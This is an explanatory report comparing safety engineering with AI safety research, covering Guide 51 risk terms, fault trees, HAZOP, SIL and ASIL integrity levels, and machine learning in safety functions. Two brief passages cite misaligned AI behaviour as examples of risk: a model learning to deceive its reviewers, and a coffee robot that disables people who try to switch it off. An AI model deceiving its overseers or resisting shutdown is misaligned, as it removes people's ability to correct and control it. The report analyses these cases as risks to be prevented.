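# What safety engineers mean by AI safety

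## Safety as an engineering term

Two research communities use the term "AI safety" for different work. One is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to keep aircraft, reactors, chemical plants and medical devices from hurting anyone. Its members set safety requirements for a particular machine and gather evidence that the machine meets them. The other community studies what very capable AI might do to the world, including AI more capable than any person, and how to keep such systems acting as people want. *A tale of two research communities* (2020), a University of York blog post by Francis Rhys Ward, compares the two for researchers in either field who want to understand the other. Ward had worked in the first community and was researching how AI can learn human values at the time.

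Engineers at manufacturers and their suppliers do most of the work in the first community. Independent assessors and certification bodies check it, and in many industries a regulator has to approve the product before it goes into service. McDermid, Jia and Habli note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that the checkers are generally more independent when the product could do more harm.

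The second community is much younger. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger a superintelligent machine could pose to human survival. Its members now work at AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at public institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and at organisations such as Apollo Research that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

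This report needs some of their terms. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. It can then hold a conversation or write a program. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

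### Harm, hazard and risk

Many product safety standards take their basic terms from a short document, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers know as Guide 51. ISO and IEC, the two international federations that publish technical standards, wrote it for the committees that draft those standards. The table illustrates the guide's main terms with a syringe pump, a bedside device that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate.

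| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | Syringe pump |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | A patient stops breathing after too much painkiller |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A wrong dose rate |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The pump delivers ten times the prescribed rate |
| Risk | How likely the harm is, combined with how severe it would be | The chance that an infusion ends in an overdose, together with how badly an overdose hurts |
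| Residual risk | The risk that remains after all protective measures | The chance of an overdose that persists once the pump has a rate limiter and an alarm |

McDermid and colleagues use the same pump as their example and name the wrong dose rate as the hazard. A stricter reader of Guide 51 could call the drug itself the hazard and count the wrong rate as part of the hazardous event. Either convention works if the team uses it consistently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) asks AI developers for the same consistency.

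In Guide 51, the probability component of risk includes exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose a hospital gives 100,000 infusions of a strong painkiller a year, the pump runs far too fast in one of every 10,000, and nurses prevent injury in nine of every ten such cases. The hospital should then expect 100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1 injured patient a year. If a better alarm lets nurses prevent injury in 99 of every 100 cases, the expected number falls to one patient every ten years. The alarm lowers the risk without changing the severity of an overdose, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk.

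Whether that pump is safe depends on how much risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, given the current values of society. A pump that injures somebody every ten years can therefore be safe. ISO/IEC recognize that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and they advise against using it as an adjective where it adds no information. For example, they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

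They also require a designer to plan for more than the intended use. The designer must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The guide explicitly includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. A manufacturer cannot dismiss a hazard on the grounds that the customer ignored the manual.

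### Missiles, reactors and chemical plants

Rigorous methods for preventing industrial accidents mostly date from after the Second World War, though concern about such accidents is older. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) explains why several industries took up the problem at about the same time. Nuclear authorities were defending reactors in public debate, and civil aviation had to persuade a sceptical public to fly. Chemical companies were running larger plants with more lethal contents, and the US military was developing ballistic missiles.

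Missiles forced the biggest change of method. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 lives, and investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots, which they could not do with missiles. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one silo accident, which Leveson retells from an Air Force manual, the elevator's drive mechanism failed in the last five feet as the crew lowered a fuelled missile after an exercise. The designers had chosen the elevator's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and had not considered that the crew would also need to lower one.

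Many of these losses came from design, operations and management, and from the interfaces between parts. Each engineer had looked after his own component. The usual remedy, which engineers called "fly-fix-fly", was to investigate an accident, correct its cause and carry on. This stops the same accident from happening twice, but with nuclear warheads even one accident was unacceptable. The Air Force issued a specification for "system safety" in 1962, and Gordon (1964) presented it in *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems* as a new methodology that had come out of costly missile mishaps. NASA took up system safety after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Leveson (2013) complains in *An Introduction to System Safety* that NASA later replaced many of these practices with reliability engineering, which tries to stop components from failing and can miss dangers that arise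 between them.

Nuclear engineers instead put several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, so that a serious accident requires a disturbance, a failed protection system and a failed physical barrier together. If those failures are independent, their probabilities multiply and the result is tiny. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of such methods to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Leveson observes that the assumption of independence rested on the barriers working by different physical principles, and that it no longer holds once software replaces the physical devices.

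McDermid and colleagues date the first methods for assuring software to the 1980s, when it had become a critical part of dangerous machines. Software does not wear out. It misbehaves because someone specified or wrote it incorrectly, and it will do so again whenever the same conditions return, so the kind of failure rate that engineers measure for valves is of little use for software. Standards instead required more rigorous development and checking where a malfunction would have worse consequences, which engineers express as graded integrity levels. An autonomous car, which perceives the road and makes its own decisions, can injure someone even when every part is working. Engineers therefore now also assess whether the intended function is safe, which earlier practice took for granted.

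### The order of remedies

Engineers are expected to consider remedies for a hazard in order of priority. Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. ISO/IEC's reason is that a property of the design is likely to keep working, whereas even good guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users might not follow instructions. *MIL-STD-882C*, a 1993 revision of the US military system safety standard first published in 1969, has a similar order: design for minimum risk, safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training.

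For the syringe pump, the best remedy would be a syringe too small to hold a harmful dose. If treatment requires a larger dose, a separate circuit can stop the motor when it exceeds a fixed rate. An alarm is the next choice, and a line in the nurses' training is the last. Cost and timing are also reasons to consider the remedies in this order. Leveson estimates that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made early in a project, and finds that protective equipment added to a finished design usually costs more and works less well.

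Some risk always remains. Feakins and colleagues describe the whole sequence as eliminating the hazard, reducing the risk where elimination is impossible, and then deciding openly what to do about the risk that is left. A named risk owner either accepts this residual risk or spends more on reducing it, and the developer documents every step. They apply the sequence to a frontier model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The training data is too large for the developer to remove all the relevant science, so it trains the model to refuse such requests and adds further guardrails. The residual risk is the chance that a harmful answer still gets through, and the risk owner is accountable for it.

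### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP

Engineers have to find hazards and their causes before they can rank remedies. In fault tree analysis, they start from one unwanted outcome, the "top event", and work backwards through AND and OR gates to the combinations of basic faults that could produce it. A combination with no unnecessary faults is called a minimal cut set. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that analysts covered the whole Minuteman missile system with just three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

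Take a massive overdose as the top event for the pump. It happens if the controller commands too high a rate (A) and, in addition, either the rate limiter has failed (B) or a nurse has set the limiter for another drug (C). The minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, and for small, independent probabilities

P(overdose) ≈ P(A) × P(B) + P(A) × P(C).

With invented values of 1/1,000 for A, 1/1,000 for B and 1/100 for C, this gives about 11 in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the wrong setting, so a clearer settings screen would reduce the risk far more than a sturdier limiter. If one faulty power supply can upset the controller and disable the limiter together, which is a common cause failure, the probabilities of A and B can't simply be multiplied, and the true probability could be far higher.

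Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the components, asks how each can fail, and traces each failure up to its effect on the whole system. A common extension, FMECA, ranks the failures by how critical they are. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of taking astronauts to the Moon and back, so NASA avoided such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986 and came to depend on FMEA instead.

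In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, a team of people who know the plant applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow, pressure or temperature in each part of the design. The team asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a British defence guide, works through the refuelling of a ship at sea. Under "no flow", the team finds that a closed valve could make a pump run dry and possibly start a fire, so it proposes an automatic cut-out. Under "reverse flow", it finds that fuel could siphon back when a sailor disconnects the hose, so it proposes a non-return valve. The chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, links it to problems at rapidly growing plants, one of which ICI abandoned within six months of start-up.

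Safety specialists disagree about how far the older methods suit AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, rejects FMEA and fault trees for AI because they were developed around random hardware failures, while AI systems fail because of their design. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adapt both methods. Their FMEA example treats a model's alignment training as the component and the model's learning to deceive its reviewers as the failure mode. Khlaaf's objection seems strongest against estimates of likelihood. Touzet and colleagues can only put the likelihood of such deception at "low but non-zero", which is too vague for engineers to accept for a valve. The objection seems weaker against fault tree diagrams, because a fault tree is primarily a qualitative model and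 can include human and software errors.

### The same words in the other community

Researchers on frontier risk have borrowed much of this vocabulary and changed the meaning of some of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) repeats the Guide 51 definition of risk almost word for word in its glossary, but there a hazard is often a capability, property or tendency of the model itself. McDermid and colleagues argue that a capability such as acquiring computing resources is neither a hazard nor a failure mode, because it might be used to make pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer, and nobody can judge the risk without knowing the application. Engineers also differ among themselves about what "hazard" means. In STPA, a method of hazard analysis built on Leveson's work, a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss.

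Khlaaf's sharper complaint is that alignment is not enough for safety. In engineering terms, what people intend a system to do is a requirement, and safety has to cover the harm a system can cause while meeting its requirements. In her example of a driverless car, getting into the correct lane for a turn is a system requirement. Not crossing a lane boundary when that would force another driver to brake or swerve hard is a safety requirement, and a car could meet the first requirement while violating the second.

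The distinction is sound, but it separates the two communities less cleanly than she suggests. Ward's post includes a standard example from alignment research, in which a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee disables anyone who tries to stop it, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. An alignment researcher would say that the goal left out most of what the owner wanted, while a safety engineer would say that the robot met its specification and hurt someone, which is the kind of case Khlaaf wants safety to cover. The researcher would probably start by fixing the robot's goal, and the engineer, following Guide 51, by asking why a machine that carries coffee needs to be strong enough to overpower a person.

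## Functional safety and integrity levels

Guide 51 puts remedies like a weaker robot first, but many machines have to be dangerous to be useful. A reactor vessel must hold hot fluid under pressure, and a car must be able to brake hard. Engineers therefore add systems that detect a dangerous condition and act on it. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on these systems working correctly. Its central standard is IEC 61508, first published in 1998 and revised in 2010.

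A failure of this kind preceded the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. *How functional safety helps to save lives* (Erdmann, 2008) describes how a switch that should have detected overfilling failed while workers pumped fuel into a tank. The fuel spilled, vaporised and exploded. Nobody died, but the fire burned for four days and damaged nearby homes.

### Safety functions and the lifecycle

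An analysis under IEC 61508 starts from the "equipment under control", the machine or plant that contains the hazard. A control system runs this equipment in normal operation, for example by adjusting the outlet valve on a pressure vessel. A safety function is a specific action that brings the equipment to a safe state or keeps it in one, such as closing the inlet valve when the pressure passes a limit. The sensor, logic unit and valve that perform this action form a safety-related system. Engineers prefer to keep this system separate from the ordinary control system, so that one fault cannot both cause the dangerous pressure and disable the protection against it.

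Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, quotes the standard's definition of functional safety as the part of overall safety that "depends on the correct functioning of" these electronic systems and of other protective measures. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, limits the term to active electrical and electronic systems that respond to hazardous situations. A dike around a tank protects people passively, so she counts it under the wider heading of technical safety.

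Every safety function needs two requirements. One describes the action, such as closing the inlet valve within two seconds once the pressure reaches 12 bar. The other states how reliable the action must be, which engineers call its safety integrity.

The standard divides the work into a lifecycle of 16 phases, from concept to decommissioning. Analysts examine the equipment as if it had no protection, find its hazards and decide how much the risk has to fall. They specify safety functions only after this, and other engineers then design, install and test them. The plant's owner may run the finished system for 10 to 30 years, and has to keep recording failures and recalculating whether each function still meets its target. If the system is modified, the team goes back to whichever phase the change affects.

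The IEC wrote IEC 61508 partly as a basis for other standards. IEC 61511 applies it to process plants, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Manufacturers who sell to several industries often follow IEC 61508 itself and pay an independent company such as TÜV or Exida to certify their products.

### Random and systematic failures

Until the 1980s, protection systems used electromechanical relays, whose behaviour engineers could follow fairly easily. Programmable controllers could do far more, but many specialists doubted they belonged in a safety system. Software was harder to check, people could change it too easily, and a fault could stay hidden for years until particular conditions triggered it.

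These worries concern a different kind of failure from the one engineers had learned to expect with relays. A random hardware failure comes from physical wear or chance, as when a valve spring corrodes. Engineers can estimate how often this will happen from experience with thousands of similar springs. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or production, as every software failure does. If a programmer enters the pressure limit in the wrong unit, every copy of the system will miss the same dangerous pressure every time. Hardware can fail systematically too, for example when a designer chooses a seal that the fluid dissolves.

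Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate the probability of random hardware failures and compare it with a numerical target. For systematic failures, they follow prescribed methods of specification, design, programming and checking, which become more rigorous as the function becomes more important. A component's "systematic capability", graded from 1 to 4, indicates how demanding a safety function it is fit for, given how it was developed.

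Redmill (2000) writes in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that even the lowest integrity level calls for sound basic practice: a quality system, documented and repeatable development, thorough verification and independent assessment. In *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, the chip maker Analog Devices counts more than 200 requirements in the standard that should together give software 16 desirable properties, such as correctness, predictability and freedom from ambiguity. Developers follow the lifecycle, and the properties are supposed to result from it rather than being built in separately.

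### The four safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level, or SIL, is one of four grades stating how dependable a safety function must be. The target takes one of two forms. If the function has to act less than once a year on average, engineers use the probability that it fails when needed. If it acts more often, or works continuously, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives these bands:

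| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Redmill explains that the figures in the two columns differ by a factor of 10⁴ because a year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour is about 0.1 a year. Lundteigen regards anything better than SIL 4 as unrealistic. Some industries exclude SIL 4 as well, although many functions in railway signalling meet it.

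Take the pressure vessel again, and suppose that its outlet valve sticks shut once in ten years. The pressure then rises and the safety function has to act, so the demand rate is 0.1 a year. Suppose also that the owner will tolerate a rupture no more than once in 20,000 years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The highest permissible probability of failure on demand is

5 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴.

The function may fail in one of every 2,000 demands, which puts it in the SIL 3 band.

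The owner can divide the reduction between more than one protection. Lundteigen, whose example also needs a factor of 2,000, divides it between an electronic function that fails in at most one of 100 demands and another kind of protection that fails in at most one of 20. The product is again 5 × 10⁻⁴. The electronic function then needs only SIL 2. Its target lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and she chooses the stricter level. For the vessel, the other protection could be a mechanical relief valve, which gets no SIL because the standard does not cover purely mechanical equipment. The multiplication is valid only if the two protections fail independently, and the calculation leaves no margin for uncertainty.

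### Redundancy and common cause failure

A shutdown valve may stand open for months, so nobody notices that it has stuck until a test or an emergency. If technicians test the valve at intervals of τ, a failure stays hidden for τ/2 on average. With a failure rate of λ, the probability of failure on demand is therefore roughly λτ/2. A valve that sticks once in 50 years and is tested yearly has a probability of 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 in 100. Testing it every six months would halve that.

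One such valve falls well short of the vessel's target of 1 in 2,000. Two valves can be installed in series so that either one can stop the flow. If they fail independently, both are stuck in roughly 1/100 × 1/100 of demands, or 1 in 10,000, which is five times better than the target.

But the valves probably have the same maker, fluid and maintenance crew. Any of these could lead to a common cause failure, as the shared power supply could in the syringe pump. Suppose that a tenth of each valve's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a deposit in the fluid. Shared causes alone would then disable the pair in 1/10 × 1/100 of demands, or 1 in 1,000, and the design would miss its target by a factor of two. A third identical valve would hardly help, because the deposit would block it too. To reach the target with two valves, the engineers would have to reduce the shared fraction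 to about 4 percent.

They can do that by separating the valves physically, having different crews work on them, or using different technologies. In another of Lundteigen's examples, a tank has an electronic shutdown and a mechanical relief valve, but its calculated rate of dangerous overpressure is still once in 833 years. She adds an electronic function that vents the tank to a flare. This does much the same job as the relief valve by other means, and needs to work in only 19 of 20 demands to reduce the rate to about once in 16,700 years.

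People can easily trust numbers like these too much, even for hardware. *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements* (Abrahamsen and Røed, 2010) warns that a calculated probability can hide uncertainty in the assumptions behind it. IEC 61508 partly guards against this by setting minimum levels of hardware redundancy as well as a numerical target.

### Integrity levels for cars

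A safety function can create hazards of its own. Redmill gives the example of a fire protection system that releases its smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire. Automatic emergency braking prevents collisions, but it can also cause one if it brakes hard for no reason.

Car makers assess such hazards under ISO 26262, which grades them with an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. There is usually no agreed tolerable rate of harm from one malfunction in one model of car, so analysts rate the situation in which the malfunction would occur by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how badly the malfunction could injure people, exposure is how much time cars spend in that situation, and controllability is how likely the people involved, including other road users, are to avoid the harm.

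| Rating | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situations | At least 99 percent of people would avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1 percent of driving time | 90 to 99 percent would avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | 1 to 10 percent of driving time | Fewer than 90 percent would avoid it |
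| 4 | (not used) | More than 10 percent of driving time | (not used) |

The standard gives the result in a lookup table, but adding the three ratings gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. Each of the three scales also has a zero rating for cases that need no ASIL.

Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway brakes at full force with an empty road ahead. The car behind could hit it fast enough to kill someone, so severity is 3. Motorway driving makes up more than a tenth of average driving time, so exposure is 4. Many following drivers could not stop or swerve in time, so controllability is 3. The ratings add up to 10, so the requirement that the car not brake hard without cause gets ASIL D.

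Another analyst might lower exposure to 3, which gives ASIL C, if the car close behind that the harm requires is present for only 5 percent of driving time. The designers can also reduce the rating by limiting automatic braking so that at least 90 percent of following drivers could cope. Controllability then improves to 2, which again gives ASIL C. The limit must be as dependable as ASIL D requires, because the original hazard returns without it.

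This calculation leaves out the likelihood that the braking system will malfunction. The ASIL is a requirement the system must meet, so using the system's expected failure rate to calculate it would be circular. For random hardware failures at ASIL D, ISO 26262 gives a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. As with SILs, a higher level also means more rigorous development. Redmill describes earlier guidelines from the British motor industry that used controllability alone, because the consequences of losing control of a car seemed too speculative to rate.

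### Components without a known vehicle

A company that makes radar sensors or braking software may sell the same product to ten car makers, and cannot analyse the hazards of cars that do not exist yet. ISO 26262 allows it to develop the product as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a vehicle, writes down the safety requirements and ASIL the product would have in that vehicle, and develops the product to meet them. The car maker must later check every assumption against the real vehicle and resolve any mismatch.

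For instance, a radar supplier might assume that the car will confirm an obstacle with its camera before braking hard. If a car maker fits the radar to a model without a camera, the supplier's analysis no longer supports the claim that the car is safe from unintended braking, even though the radar is unchanged.

McDermid and colleagues find this kind of analysis hard in practice. The supplier has to foresee which features of an unknown vehicle will matter, and nobody will check an assumption that the supplier didn't think to write down. Redmill had made a similar complaint about IEC 61508. He said it was incorrect to speak of a "SIL 3 component", because a level belongs to a safety function in a particular application. A seemingly trivial difference between an old use and a new one can matter a great deal. The difficulty grows with the number of possible uses, so it is greatest for general-purpose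 products.

### Whether the methods deliver the numbers

Engineers have argued about SILs for as long as the standard has existed. Some of the arguments come from loose usage. Redmill reports hearing that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", a claim that came from a British defence standard, which allowed such combinations only under strict conditions of independence. The deeper dispute is about software. A SIL implies a failure rate for the whole safety function, including its software, but the standard controls software by prescribing methods, and critics ask how anyone can know that these methods achieve that rate.

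*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) puts the lowest failure rate that statistical testing can generally demonstrate before release at between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ an hour. It cites a well-known estimate by Butler and Finelli that showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ an hour, as for the most critical aircraft software, would take 114,155 years, or a billion hours. Even SIL 1 in continuous operation would take too long to demonstrate on a single test rig. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ an hour would take about 460,000 hours, or more than 50 years, without a dangerous failure. A hundred copies could do it in about six months, provided that the test conditions matched real use.

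Habli and colleagues therefore see a large "inductive gap" between a good development process and a low failure rate. The aviation software standard DO-178B explicitly does not infer one from the other, and it warns safety assessors against using its software levels as failure rates. The inference is more tempting with IEC 61508 because its levels have numbers attached.

Measurements from real projects are scarce, and the ones that critics cite are not encouraging. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, examined a safety-related program of 200,000 lines whose developers had followed a process that complied with SIL 1. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained at release. He then applied a worst-case formula. If N faults remain after T hours of realistic testing, and developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure,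 the failure rate is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. With 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gives a worst-case mean time between dangerous failures of 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000.

The program did better than this bound, running for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, but Bishop's most generous estimate was still only 14,000 hours. The whole system met its safety requirements because measures outside the software limited the harm. Bishop also observes that larger programs tend to have more faults, so the same methods might meet SIL 1 in a program of 10,000 lines and fall far short of it in one of 200,000. No fixed list of methods can therefore guarantee a failure rate for programs of every size.

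In a conference talk, *Issues in Safety Assurance*, Thomas (2003) called for abolishing SILs. He cited an analysis of aircraft software by German and Mooney, who found no significant difference in defects between code written to the highest DO-178B level and code written to the level below. Thomas argued that impossible targets lead engineers to concentrate on satisfying the standard. He also argued that the methods that do reduce defects save money, so developers should use them at every level. He wanted every safety system to have a formal specification, with either independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing as evidence.

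The aircraft data support abolition less strongly than they seem to, because they compare only two neighbouring levels and only about 1 percent of the defects had any bearing on safety. They also show that methods matter. Code in SPARK, a language suited to mathematical checking, had one defect per 250 lines, while code in C had one per 6 to 60 lines. This supports prescribing good methods, but not necessarily reserving them for the higher levels.

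Defenders of SILs can also point out that a failure probability gives a programmer no guidance. Lundteigen values the levels because engineers can use them to decide how much effort to put into architecture, software, procedures and tools, and because the calculated probabilities leave out some kinds of failure. Bishop partly defends requiring stricter methods at higher SILs, because each step up requires ten times fewer dangerous faults, which makes stricter methods reasonable even if nobody knows how much they achieve. Redmill also accepts that following the prescribed process increases confidence in the software. On this evidence, a SIL is a sensible way to set a target and decide how much care to take, but a certificate showing that developers followed the SIL 3 methods is poor evidence that their software fails as rarely as the SIL 3 band implies.

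### The third edition

The IEC has been revising IEC 61508 for several years. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, announced the first committee draft in October 2022 and predicted that some of it would make people "very unhappy". Voting on the final draft of part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists that part as in development. The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027. Until then the 2010 edition remains current.

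Some of the changes relate to the old complaints. Bishop had asked for separate terms for the dependability of a safety function and the rigour of its software development, and the new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability a component achieves. Part 2, on hardware, adds requirements on common cause failures. Part 1 adds requirements on the independence of those who check the work and clarifies how the standard's scope relates to AI. For software, IEC (2026) lists new requirements on support tools and on repeating tests after a change, but no measured failure rates for the methods the standard prescribes.

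## Machine learning inside a safety function

Even for ordinary software, a SIL is a weak guide to how rarely the program will fail. Machine learning makes this problem harder, because nobody writes the rules that the finished program follows. TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC, 2024), gives the example of a robot truck that carries materials around a warehouse. A neural network uses images from the truck's cameras to estimate the distance to everything in view. Ordinary software then turns the estimates into a 3D view and stops the motors if something is too close.

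This "protective stop" is a safety function that depends on the network. A neural network is a long calculation with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by having a computer adjust the parameters until the network's answers match the correct ones for a large set of example images.

### Why a trained network resists certification

Under IEC 61508, confidence in safety software rests largely on a complete specification, a design that engineers can trace to that specification, and code review. The argument against certifying a trained network is that it has none of these in the usual form, so evidence of its safety must come from somewhere else.

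The first premise is broadly right, but it overlooks the gaps in conventional software specifications. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), considers the rule that no vehicle may pass a red light. The rule seems complete, but it doesn't cover a broken signal or a police officer waving the driver through. Developers of conventional software can, however, trace each behaviour back to a requirement. When the system does something unexpected, they can usually find the code responsible and see which requirement was wrong or missing.

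Developers cannot easily write down what pedestrians, including people in wheelchairs, look like in an image, so they choose example images to train a neural network. These images and the formula that scores the network's errors replace a detailed specification. But engineers can still specify what the network must achieve. ISO/IEC point to existing standards for safety sensors, which define person detection by measurable results, such as how many samples must return a value within a tolerance, regardless of the technology used.

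Traceability suffers more. In conventional software, engineers can usually add a measure for each hazard and test it separately. Suppose the warehouse robot overlooks a kneeling worker and the developers add images of kneeling people to the training set. Retraining changes parameters that also affect how the network detects other people, so correcting one hazard can make another worse.

Engineers can still review the code that runs the network against IEC 61508, but this gives little assurance. The standard's methods include tests that execute every statement and every branch of a program. A typical network performs the same arithmetic on every image and has hardly any branches, so a test with one image could execute nearly all of the code. The behaviour that matters depends on the parameters, which nobody can interpret in a large network.

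This does not apply to every learned component. Some have so few parameters that engineers can check them by hand, or can extract the learned rule and program it conventionally. A trained network also generally gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are systematic failures, though people often describe such networks as random.

The conclusion therefore holds for large networks. ISO/IEC describe two other sources of evidence. Engineers can try to understand the network well enough to treat it as ordinary software, which is generally harder, or they can examine how its developers built and tested it. To examine the development, they start from the hazard analysis and ask whether the data include every dangerous scenario, all reasonable variations of each, and enough varied examples. They also ask whether the network's answers stay the same when an image changes in ways a person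 would consider irrelevant.

Tests can rarely cover every combination of conditions. If ten features of a scene, such as lighting, posture and clothing, can each take four values, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. ISO/IEC mention pairwise coverage as a substitute, in which every pair of values from different features appears together in at least one test. This example has 720 pairs, and each scene contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover them all. Those scenes can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a kneeling worker, dark clothes and a broken lamp.

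The IET advises developers to apply existing standards to every part of the system where they can. For the other parts, they should justify using equivalent evidence, which methods such as AMLAS help them organise. If they cannot do that either, the IET advises them to keep the AI away from anything that affects safety.

### The position of IEC 61508

The software part of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI in a table of software architecture techniques. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* gives the rating as "not recommended" above SIL 1, with no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" means strong advice against a technique, and that anyone who uses it anyway should justify doing so, so the rating is not quite a ban. Some other functional safety standards forbid AI outright, according to ISO/IEC.

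The entry's full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Read literally, it concerns software that uses AI to correct faults, which the warehouse robot's network does not do. Analog Devices treat it as guidance on AI in general, which is the more cautious reading. On either reading, an assessor gets no criteria for accepting or rejecting a particular network. In 2022 KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from a German body that deals with standards and workplace safety, criticised IEC 61508 because it contained no usable information on AI and its revision was not due to add any.

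Two years later ISO/IEC listed the entry as under review for a future edition. According to the IEC's description, the third edition clarifies how the standard's scope relates to AI, but a separate group is writing the detailed requirements for learned components. Railway engineers are also cautious. A 2026 draft amendment to their software standard, iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would acknowledge AI's potential in areas not critical to safety and clarify the rules for AI in support tools.

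### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three relations between AI and safety functions. AI can perform the safety function, as in the warehouse robot. A conventional safety function can protect people from equipment that AI controls. Engineers can also use AI to design and develop safety functions.

ISO/IEC then grade each use of AI by how directly it can affect the safety function. The examples in this table are illustrations.

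| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions | The network behind the robot's protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A program that diagnoses worn sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates shutdown logic |
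| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A tool that checks the requirements for an alarm |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller whose errors make the safety function act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A stock-keeping program on a separate computer |

At levels A1 to C, the AI must finish learning before anyone uses the system. Only level D allows the AI to keep learning in operation.

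In *AI and Functional safety* (2024), Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig expect AI to be used in a plant's shutdown functions only in rare cases. They see more immediate uses in supporting work, such as comparing a new hazard analysis with old ones or classifying equipment failures. If AI is used in a shutdown function, they would add phases to the safety lifecycle for preparing data, training the model, watching for changes in its inputs and deciding when to retrain it. Existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases.

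The other half of the scheme grades the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards, such as a simple linear formula whose parameters they set by hand from their knowledge of the machine. The mathematical libraries a neural network uses can also be Class I, even if the network itself is not.

In Class II, existing standards cover only part of what safety requires, but engineers know other methods that can cover the rest. This class includes the robot's network and a network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images. For the car, ISO/IEC show how developers can specify the data instead of the behaviour. For example, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image pixel by pixel, and a third person marks a random tenth of the images again.

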